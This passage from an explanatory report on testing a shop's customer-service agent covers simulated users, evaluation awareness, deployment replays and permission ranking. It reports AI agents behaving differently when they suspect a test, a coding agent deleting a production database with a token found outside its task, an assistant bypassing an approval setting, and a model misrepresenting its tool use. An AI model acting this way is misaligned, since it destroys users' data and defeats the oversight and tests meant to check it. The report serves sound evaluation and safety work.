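Both studies are also limited because the participants were acting. Someone paid to return an air purifier has no purifier and no reason to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator each conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and used another model to label both the real and the simulated message. Among customers who ended up not buying, 25.1% of real messages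 showed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of simulated ones. For customers who did buy, the simulated messages were close to the real ones.

This single-author preprint is about buying a matchmaking service, which is very different from asking a shop about a parcel. But shop customers also abandon conversations. For example, a customer might stop replying after the agent's third question and later dispute the charge with the bank. Tests with a simulated user that keeps going until it reaches its goal can't measure how often that would happen.

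### Keeping to the instructions

A simulator can also fail in a simpler way, by not following its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured this for seven simulators on 375 tasks in telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. For each task, a language model turned the simulator's private instructions into a short list of criteria, such as not inventing facts and not giving information before the agent asks for it. A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulator meets every criterion that applies.

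The agent was GPT-5.5 in every run, but its average task score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the conversations that the agent passed, the simulator had broken its instructions. One simulated telecoms customer opened with his name and phone number, although the agent was supposed to find these out. Another claimed to be turning off a phone's airplane mode but never did.

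The pass rate is a poor guide to these breaches. Simulators gave information too early in 480 conversations, far more often than they abandoned the customer's goal. Early disclosure lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, and in some comparisons the agent did better. Among successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the simulator disclosed too much, but received the same credit.

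Jain and Sandhu say they measure whether a simulated user follows its specification, not whether it resembles a real person. A simulator could meet all their criteria and still write nothing like a customer, while a real caller who blurts out a phone number would fail. The measure also has weaknesses as a test of whether simulators follow their specifications. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and only one person checked a sample. A separate mechanical check found 54 telecoms conversations in which the simulator skipped a required action, and 23 of them had passed every criterion.

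Other ways of grading simulators have similar gaps. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) put ten faults into simulated users and tested whether three existing sets of measures detected them. Each set detected only five or six. All three missed a simulator that favoured one agent over others, and their combined scores rose when simulators were told to accept broken work. The team's own measures caught all ten faults, but the team had also chosen the faults. A high simulator score therefore rules out some problems, but not necessarily the one that matters for a report's claim.

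### What simulators are good for

The first reason to use simulators is cost. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the simulator's side of a conversation cost between $0.006 and $0.18. At those prices, the shop could run its 400 scenarios for roughly $3 to $74. Paying 400 people for ten minutes each would cost far more, and the shop would have to do it again after every change to the prompt.

Simulators also make repetition practical. Yao and colleagues ran each task several times and found that GPT-4o, then their best agent, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks. The chance that it would succeed in all eight of eight attempts at the same task was below 25%. Eight fresh conversations with people for every task would be slow, and anyone who repeated a task would learn it. The shop ran each scenario only once, so it didn't use this advantage.

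Simulators are most useful for comparing two versions of an agent. If the same simulator is too cooperative with both versions, much of the effect cancels out, unless the change affects something the simulator hides. For example, if a new version of the shop's agent often forgets to ask for the order number, a simulator that always volunteers the number would give both versions the same score. The shop wouldn't discover the fault until real customers encountered it.

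Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. The shop could have people who don't work on the agent play the customer in 40 of its scenarios. That is too few to measure a small difference in pass rates, but enough to see whether people's messages resemble the simulator's.

### What to look for in a report

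A reader should look for four things in any report that relies on simulated users:

- Which simulator played the users, including its model version and its instructions. Without these nobody can repeat the test, or tell whether a better result came from a better agent or an easier customer.
- Whether the testers tried a second simulator, and how far the result moved. A large change is a warning about the number. A small one is mildly reassuring, but two simulators can share the same habits.
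- Whether any people took the user's part. If so, the report should give how many there were, who they were and which tasks they did. Forty fluent young office workers can't stand in for all of a shop's customers.
- Whether simulated users ever pressed for something they were not entitled to, and kept pressing after the agent refused.

Reading a few complete transcripts helps with all four. If every simulated customer gives a name, an order number and a clear request in the first message, and thanks the agent at the end, the test was probably easier than serving real customers.

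The last item matters most for an agent that can issue refunds. Staff wrote the shop's scenarios from its help pages, so most of the simulated customers probably wanted things that the shop offers. Passing those scenarios is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a customer who asks for a refund three months too late and keeps insisting after being refused. Testers have to create such customers deliberately. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a retail agent, and pairs every forbidden request with a related one that the policy allows, so that an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

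Handing the conversation to staff can hide an agent's weakness, just as refusing can. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes agents that transferred difficult customers to a human far too readily. The researchers dropped eight scenarios in which a transfer was the correct answer, because an agent could pass them without dealing with the customer. The shop's agent can also transfer customers, so a test with persistent customers should report both how often the agent transferred them and how often it paid out wrongly.

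## Checking whether the agent can tell that it is being tested

The shop's agent might refuse a doubtful refund in a test but pay the same refund in the live shop, because the test's polite customer and perfect records suggest that it is being graded. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model says so. If the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its 97% pass rate measures only how it behaves when tested.

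Test awareness can also make an agent look less safe than it is, because an agent that thinks nothing is at stake may take risks it would avoid in real use. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, one model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with the hazardous task. Since awareness can raise or lower the pass rate, a reader can't correct for it by subtracting a few points.

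### Recognition and changed behaviour

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

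The wording of the question makes a large difference. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind tasks from GDPval, a set of professional tasks, it almost never called them tests, but it usually did when asked where the same tasks came from. Asking also hints that a task may be a test, so these scores measure whether a model can recognise tests when asked, not how often it does so unprompted while working.

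The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is more mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another study the paper cites, adding remarks about being tested to models' reasoning, or deleting them, had little effect on the models' answers.

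Comparing episodes in which a model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't can mislead. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the benchmark found overall that awareness did not systematically influence outcomes. The gap may exist because an obvious hazard makes a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. The kind of test that the model suspects may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links suspicion of an ability test to compliance, and warns that the overall awareness rate can change while the part relevant to safety does not. A capable agent is likely to recognize a test, but the effect on a particular pass rate is unknown until somebody measures it.

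### Clues in the environment and clues in the task

An agent can recognise a test from its environment, such as a refund tool that never returns an error, or from its task, such as a stranger asking it to erase ten accounts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separated these two sources of awareness in a case study published in April 2026.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The team started with Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model, the evaluator, plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call. These results often looked fake, so the team inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and built a harness that imitated Claude Code's tools and session management.

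To find out which clues remained, the team used real coding sessions between AISI staff and Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the team ran those tasks again in the test harness. The real and simulated sessions had the same ordinary tasks, so a model that could tell them apart was probably relying on clues in the environment. The team also compared the real sessions with the sabotage scenarios, where both the task and the environment differed.

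On the ordinary tasks, the best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the test from a pair of transcripts 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and most of the models did worse than that. But on the sabotage scenarios, every model in the comparison could still tell which transcript was the test, and often cited the high stakes as the reason. The new harness had removed most of the clues in the environment but not those in the task.

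Testers can fix an unrealistic environment, but Souly and colleagues think that some awareness of being tested, caused by the tasks themselves, is unavoidable. They argue that this does little harm if the agent meets the same tasks in deployment, because it would be just as suspicious there. That is reasonable for a test in which a customer wants to close an account, but less convincing for one with more warning signs than any real case would have, such as a threatening customer, an enormous refund and a missing payment limit all in one conversation.

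The team found no confirmed sabotage, but it regards this as only initial evidence, partly because the models may have recognized that they were being tested. With reasoning switched on, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. These rates depend on which versions of a conversation the testers count. Petri's evaluator can rewind a conversation when the model becomes suspicious and try a different approach, so counting only the final versions would miss some of the suspicion. The team reported separate counts for final versions and for all versions.

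### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid many of these clues by starting from conversations that really happened. OpenAI's researchers describe a way to do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), published in July. It has five steps:

1. Software removes identifying details from recent conversations with the current model. The team takes a random sample, cuts each conversation just after a message from the user, and discards everything that follows.
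2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind of bad behaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast for live use.
5. After the release, the team grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

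The team applied this to four releases of the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour. One of these was misstating what a tool had returned, which GPT-5.2 did in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The replay predicted a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the live rate was 207.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the live rate.

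Williams and colleagues also compared the replay with OpenAI's deliberately difficult safety tests, which cover only some of the 20 behaviours. Among the 13 cases in which a live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, and the difficult tests did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

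These results come from a company testing its own models with its own graders. The team finalized its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the live results. It later corrected errors in the figures for both comparisons. The evidence is still better than most, because few evaluation reports include a prediction that anyone can later check.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the live product. Tools are especially hard to reproduce because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files and outside services, and testers can't give an unreleased model access to live systems.

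To solve this, the team had another model simulate the tool results, and tested the approach on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool calls and their results, and read some network services without changing them. A judge model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a simulator that had none of these aids and 49.5% with one that had all of them, which is close to chance. A stronger judge might still notice a difference.

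The shop could build a similar simulator from its payment system's past responses.

The replays also produced far less evaluation awareness than traditional tests. The team measured this awareness in three ways for GPT-5.2. The table compares real conversations with alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional alignment tests |
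|---|---|---|
| The model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% or more |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

On the last two measures, the rates in the alignment tests were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as high as in real use. The replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures.

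This comparison favoured the replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. These traces affect how test-like a transcript seems. Still, when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, close to its live rate of 2.2.

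### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Testers still have to invent scenarios for situations that haven't occurred yet. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) showed that extra computation can make these scenarios more realistic. Before each message or tool result, Petri's evaluator drafts four versions. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the evaluator revises it, and they repeat this once. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use.

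To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model one test transcript and one real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test about half the time. With the extra computation, the share of times the model chose the test rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Every model still recognised the test most of the time.

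Part of the remaining gap may be due to the tasks, since the real conversations were ordinary chats and the tests were safety scenarios. The researchers checked this by recreating 50 real Claude Code sessions from their opening messages. Even with the same task, neither the extra computation nor a realistic harness alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. AISI's imitation of Claude Code had come much closer to fooling earlier models. The two studies measured realism differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but an environment that fooled one model may not fool its successor.

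Running the agent in its real harness also helped. In a set of coding scenarios, it raised the rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were too small to be statistically reliable.

Making a test more realistic can cause the evaluator to drift from the test's purpose. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the scenario followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. For example, a scenario about wrongful refunds could turn into a lifelike conversation about a late parcel in which nobody asks for a refund.

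The more realistic scenarios also revealed different failures. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm was obvious, but it often went along with harm that was part of routine work, even after identifying the problem in its reasoning. Tests with obvious harm can therefore make an agent look safer than it is. The shop's agent might refuse a customer who openly asks for someone else's money, yet pay a refund to a new card when the request comes at the end of a long, friendly conversation about a damaged lamp.

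### Permissions that replay rarely reaches

A replay is realistic because it begins with situations that users and an earlier agent have already created, but for the same reason it contains little evidence about permissions that agents rarely use. Suppose one live conversation in 5,000 involves erasing a customer's account. The shop would see about ten of these a month, but a replay of 2,000 conversations would probably include none.

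Williams and colleagues likewise point out that a disastrous failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million. A larger sample helps if the situation is rare but does occur.

Replaying past conversations doesn't help with a new permission. If the shop lets its agent issue gift cards next month, no past conversation will show an agent that could issue them. The shop could add the gift-card tool to the replay, but few customers in those conversations would have asked for a gift card, because the agent they were writing to couldn't issue one. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence of how well the method works after large changes in what a model can do.

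The shop would need targeted scenarios for account erasure and gift cards, and an agent may recognise these as tests from the task alone. The evidence about the most dangerous permissions is therefore likely to come from the tests an agent recognises most easily.

### When the agent never mentions a test

Many reports count how often a model says it might be in a test. A high count is a clear warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

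A low count is much less informative, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When AISI asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, the detection rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6, yet the rate of unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Judged by the remarks alone, the newer model would have seemed less aware of being tested.

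Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch in six models. A simple classifier could often tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. But in each model, at least 93.9% of the outputs showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs would show it.

Reading the model's internal activity is not yet a dependable substitute. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave any mention of testing out of its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. The symbol is an artificial stand-in for awareness, so the result may not apply exactly to ordinary models. Still, a report that relies on such a method should show that the method works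 on the model being tested.

Testers sometimes can't see the model's reasoning. AISI recorded no unprompted awareness of being tested in GPT-5, but it had no access to that model's full reasoning, so the result is almost no evidence that the model was unaware.

### What to check

A reader can check these points in the report, or ask the testers about them:

- **How they measured awareness.** The report should give the rate of unprompted remarks and the result of asking the model directly, and state how much of its reasoning the testers could read.
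- **What they compared it with.** GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations as tests, so an awareness rate means little without the same measurement on live use.
- **Which runs they counted.** If the testers rewound or discarded runs in which the agent became suspicious, the report should include those runs in at least one count.
- **Where the clues came from.** Running ordinary live tasks in the test environment shows whether the environment gives the test away.
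- **Whether the result changed.** The most useful evidence is a second run of the same scenarios with the obvious clues removed.
- **What a replay left out.** The report should give the dates of the conversations, the kinds that the testers excluded, and how they simulated the tools. OpenAI's ChatGPT replays, for example, excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

The shop's report doesn't mention evaluation awareness. An easy first step would be to show the agent's model 50 pairs of transcripts, each with one test and one live conversation on the same subject, and ask which is the test and why. If the model repeatedly cites the tidy records and the refund tool that never fails, the shop can make both more realistic and run the 400 scenarios again. A lower pass rate wouldn't prove that the agent had behaved better because it recognized the test, since messy records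 and failed payments also make the work harder. The shop would have to read the new failures to see whether the agent had struggled with the harder conditions or had paid refunds that it used to refuse.

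## Listing permissions and ranking them by consequence

The prompt for the shop's agent tells it to refund no more than $500, but the credential it uses for the payment system has no cap. The agent therefore has permission to refund any amount. If it misreads an order and requests a $3,000 refund, the instruction in the prompt won't block the request. The payment system may refuse to refund more than the customer paid, but that limit wouldn't stop a $3,000 refund on a $3,000 order.

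Readers need a list of permissions to spot gaps like this one and to work out which actions a test most needed to cover. The shop's report doesn't include one, so they have to ask for it.

### What goes on the list

Each tool gets its own entry. For the refund tool, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Pays money back to a customer |
| Reach of the credential | Any refund that the payment system accepts |
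| Data | Not stated |
| Spending limit | $500 in the prompt, none on the credential |
| Approval | None |
| Way to undo it | Ask the customer to return the money |

In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a standard form for listing an agent's permissions. They model it on the software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and add fields for each tool's side effects, credential scope, data sensitivity, approval steps and logs. They filled in the form for 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes to the forms, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. A program that compared the old and new versions identified the type of every change. This was an easy test because the changes were already on the forms. If a company widens a credential's scope and nobody updates the form, the program can't detect the change.

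Permissions are harder to list for general tools. A shell, which runs any command the agent types, may take up one line in the settings, but it lets the agent read, change or delete every file that its user account can reach. It may also let the agent send data over the network and use any password or token stored in those files. A browser lets the agent do whatever the logged-in websites allow. A company can list the files, accounts and network addresses within the agent's reach, and the worst thing the agent could do with each, even though nobody can list every possible command.

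General tools can also leave an agent with a permission that the company thought it had removed. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token. Removing the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database that PocketOS's customers relied on. It did so with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

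In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane writes that an AI agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It needed an access token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the database and its backups.

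Railway confirms the central facts. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole Railway account, and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. The staging task, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds are details from Crane's post.

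TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says instead that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure. The two accounts may be compatible, since the task could have concerned staging while the token also gave access to production.

Abdelwahab states that Railway recovered PocketOS's database and that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports the recovery. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Two other accounts are out of date. Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, that Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible and that PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue,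 deletes company database in nine seconds* reported the loss of months of data.

Rental companies were still harmed. Crane says they had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and that a day was spent rebuilding those bookings from payments, calendars and emails. When a company judges whether it can undo an action, it should count only recovery methods it knows about and can start itself.

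One line of a permission list would have exposed the danger:

| Credential | Where it was | Purpose | What it allowed | Approval | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway token | A file on the user's machine | Managing domains | Anything in the account, including deleting production volumes | None | None through the API |

A list based on the task would have included "staging", and a list of Cursor's tools would have included "shell" or something similar, but neither would have included the token. A list of permissions therefore has to include every credential the agent was given or could find, and record what each one allows as well as what it is for.

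PocketOS might have struggled to fill in the fourth column. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of the token's power and offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace or one project existed, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Those limits control where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't say that a project token could be allowed to change domains but not delete volumes. The safest way to find out whether PocketOS's token could delete volumes would have been to create a spare one and try to delete it with the token.

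The last column was easier to fill in because Railway's API documentation described the deletion as permanent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee quoted that warning to another customer, who had lost a volume in the same way on 13 April.

Abdelwahab says that Railway now delays API deletions by 48 hours too, but the support reply to Subham in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* says they are immediate and permanent. The reply is undated and may be older than the change. Anyone who plans to rely on the delay should test it first.

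### Limits that exist only on paper

Crane says that PocketOS's project settings and Cursor's own instructions both told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Like the shop's $500 cap, these were declared limits, which depend on the model following them. Software applies an enforced limit, such as a cap on a credential, regardless of what the model does.

An approval setting may not enforce the limit its label suggests. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested the permission settings of five commercial agents. They opened new accounts, gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder, and requested tasks under each available setting. They then withdrew the access and checked whether it had ended.

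The Claude chatbot offers three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Researchers selected "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created one without asking. The browser's log recorded the request as `approvalRequired: false`. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

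The action only created a draft, which the user could delete, and the study doesn't show Claude sending an email without approval. Michael and Roesner also couldn't inspect the internals of these products, which change often. But a company that filled in the approval column from the settings screen would have made a false entry.

Other agents had different gaps. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, a reopened session kept its access to a folder, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking, although the ordinary chat mode asked first. Codex did better because its automatic reviewer is off by default and has a visible switch, but the switch applies to every tool in the session.

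The best evidence for an approval step is a log in which the agent attempts the action, the system stops it, and a person decides whether to allow it. For a spending cap, the best evidence is a log showing that the system refused a request above the cap. If a company can't show such a log for a limit, the list should record that limit as declared.

### Two scales for ranking

The Agent Reliability Profile, the standard form used earlier to describe a deployment, sorts actions into twelve classes. Hsu and colleagues order them mainly by how hard the action is to undo, from reading (A1) to creating other agents or giving them credentials (A12). Drafting is A3, contacting a customer is A7, and moving money is A9. Changes to access rights or infrastructure rank above payments, at A11, because they can give the agent more power to do harm later.

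*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of action an irreversibility weight from 0 to 1 in order to price insurance against losses that agents cause. Reading gets 0, a deletion that the company can restore gets 0.70, a committed payment gets 0.90, and a permanent deletion gets 1.00.

The table applies both scales to the shop. Neither was written for it, so some of the matches are approximate.

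| Permission | Profile class | Irreversibility weight |
|---|---|---|
| Search help pages | A1, read | 0 |
| Look up orders | A1, read | 0 |
| Read customer records | A1, read | 0 |
| Draft replies | A3, draft for a person | No matching entry |
| Change delivery addresses | A5, write internal | 0.25, if the change can be repeated safely |
| Send email | A7, external communication | 0.80 |
| Issue refunds | A9, move funds | 0.90 |
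| Close an account and erase its data | No clear match; A6 is the nearest | 1.00 |

The scales mostly agree on the order but differ on erasure. The Profile has no class for deletion. Its nearest match, A6, covers actions such as closing a case, which Hsu and colleagues call "semi-reversible". That label is too mild for erasing a customer's data. The insurance weights put erasure at the top but have no entry for granting access or creating another agent, both of which the Profile rates as very serious.

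In the insurance paper, the weight is one part of a score for each action:

$$r = \alpha\,(w_\beta\,\sigma(\beta) + w_\gamma\,\gamma + w_\delta\,\delta + w_\epsilon\,\epsilon)$$

$\alpha$ is the irreversibility weight, and $\beta$ is the "blast radius", or how much the action affects. The function $\sigma$ converts $\beta$ to a number between 0 and 1. $\gamma$ is the uncertainty of the action, $\delta$ is its timing in the run, and $\epsilon$ is how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused the loss. The $w$ terms set how much each factor counts in a given field.

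In one worked example, an agent repairs code that reads dates and then runs a migration, a bulk change to the records, on a live database. Of its ten actions, the migration has a risk score of 0.621, the code edit has 0.081, and the other eight, which read or test things, have 0. Most of the risk comes from one action, which is a good reason to rank permissions individually instead of rating the agent as a whole.

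The weights are useful for putting actions in a rough order, but they aren't exact enough to show that a payment is 90% as bad as a deletion. Xu and colleagues chose them as defaults, and they tell users to change them where backups or approval steps make an action easier to reverse. They had no insurance claims from agent failures to calibrate the weights against. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 risk labels from the paper unchanged, but those labels came from coding runs, and the researchers say the review doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

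### What an irreversibility weight leaves out

First, the weights omit scale. A refund gets 0.90 whether it is for $5 or $5,000. Suppose the agent misunderstood the returns policy and overpaid 3,000 customers by $20 each. The shop would lose $60,000, twelve times the loss from one mistaken $5,000 refund. Xu and colleagues account for scale through the blast radius and the value of what the agent can reach, so a reader who copies only the weights loses that information. They assume this value averages $2,000 for a customer with read-only uses and $250,000 for one in financial operations.

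The weight also doesn't depend on who is affected. Erasing an account with an open warranty claim could leave the customer with no proof of purchase, yet it has the same weight as erasing an account unused for years, which may do no harm. In addition to the autonomy tier, the Profile has separate entries for data sensitivity, the effect on customers and the range of people affected.

The formula can miss the risk of reading. Because $\alpha$ multiplies everything else, an action with a weight of 0 scores 0 however sensitive the data is. Yet the PocketOS deletion depended on the agent reading a file that contained a token. Reading can also lead to a privacy breach, which the shop can't undo once someone has seen another customer's address. Hsu and colleagues point out that access to sensitive data can considerably raise the risk of a read-only agent, but the Profile leaves out leaks and thefts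 that result from security flaws.

Finally, actions that are harmless alone can cause harm in combination. Suppose a caller persuades the shop's agent to change the delivery address on an order, receives the parcel there, and then claims it never arrived. The agent sees that the parcel didn't go to the address on the customer's account and pays a refund, so the caller has both the goods and the money. The address change looked minor when the agent made it, and the refund looked like compensation for a lost parcel.

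The problem is harder to see with several agents. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. No agent can do all three steps alone, so they would record the combined action and test the system as a whole. The shop's eight permissions make only 28 pairs, so someone who knows the business can read through them and ask how a dishonest customer might use each one. This check can still miss risks that involve a chain of three or more permissions.

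### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The figure covers only calls that Anthropic could sample, and some may be misclassified because the record of a call may not show whether a backup exists. In the PocketOS case, even the customer didn't know whether there was one.

A study published the next month can seem to show the opposite. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and sorted them into tools for perceiving, reasoning and acting. Action tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The growth came largely from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

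"Use" here means downloads. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers that supply these tools, which together offered 42,498 tools, but couldn't see whether anyone called a tool after downloading it. The data also exclude private tools, such as a shop's own refund tool. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but that rating is based on the occupation a tool supports and doesn't measure the worst thing the tool could do.

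The two figures don't conflict because Stein's is a share of the tools people download, while Anthropic's is a share of the calls agents make. Many actions are also reversible. A coding agent might have one tool that reads files and two that change them, so two-thirds of its tools are action tools. If it makes 1,000 calls, mostly to read files or make edits it can undo, and only eight have permanent effects, then 0.8% of its calls are irreversible.

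Rare use is no reason to rank a permission low. PocketOS lost its database through one call. If the shop's agent made five tool calls in each of its 50,000 monthly conversations, and 0.8% of those calls were irreversible, it would take about 2,000 irreversible actions a month. The shop's real share could well be higher, because its agent routinely pays refunds and sends email.

### Ranking the shop's permissions

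The shop can use the two scales for a first order and then adjust it by asking what the worst use of each permission would be under the limits that software enforces. That gives this ranking:

1. **Issue refunds.** The credential has no cap, nobody approves the payment, and the shop may never get the money back. Customers also have a reason to push for refunds, and a mistake can repeat across thousands of conversations.
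2. **Close an account and erase its data.** The weights alone would put this first. It comes second here because one mistake affects one customer and requests are probably rarer, but for that customer the loss may be permanent.
3. **Send email.** The shop can't recall a message, which might contain another customer's details or promise something the shop doesn't offer. If the tool can write to many people at once, this could belong higher.
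4. **Change delivery addresses.** Staff can correct a wrong address until the parcel leaves. After that, the goods may be gone.
5. **Read customer records.** This changes nothing in the database, but it gives the agent personal data that it could reveal to the wrong person.
6. **Look up orders.** The same risk applies, usually with less personal data.
7. **Draft replies.** A bad draft does no harm until somebody sends it.
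8. **Search help pages.** The pages are public, and searching them changes nothing.

The first five permissions are consequential because using them wrongly could cause serious harm or have effects the shop couldn't readily undo. Someone else might reasonably swap the first two, or put customer records above delivery addresses if the records contain payment details. The exact order matters less than listing all five with their real limits.

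Changing the limits also changes the ranking. If the shop put the $500 cap on the payment credential, a single mistake could cost much less, and account closure would probably move to first place. If it held erased accounts for 30 days before permanently deleting them, as Railway now delays deletions, closure would rank lower too. Both changes would alter the deployment configuration, so the shop would have to test the agent with them in place.

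## Checking whether the tests exercise consequential permissions

Account closure ranks second among the shop agent's permissions, but customers rarely ask for it. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 includes a request to close an account, and that the agent erases the customer's data in about a fifth of those. At 50,000 conversations a month, that makes 50 requests and ten erasures. If the shop picked 400 live conversations at random and turned them into scenarios, the chance that none would include a closure request is

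$$0.999^{400} \approx 67\%$$

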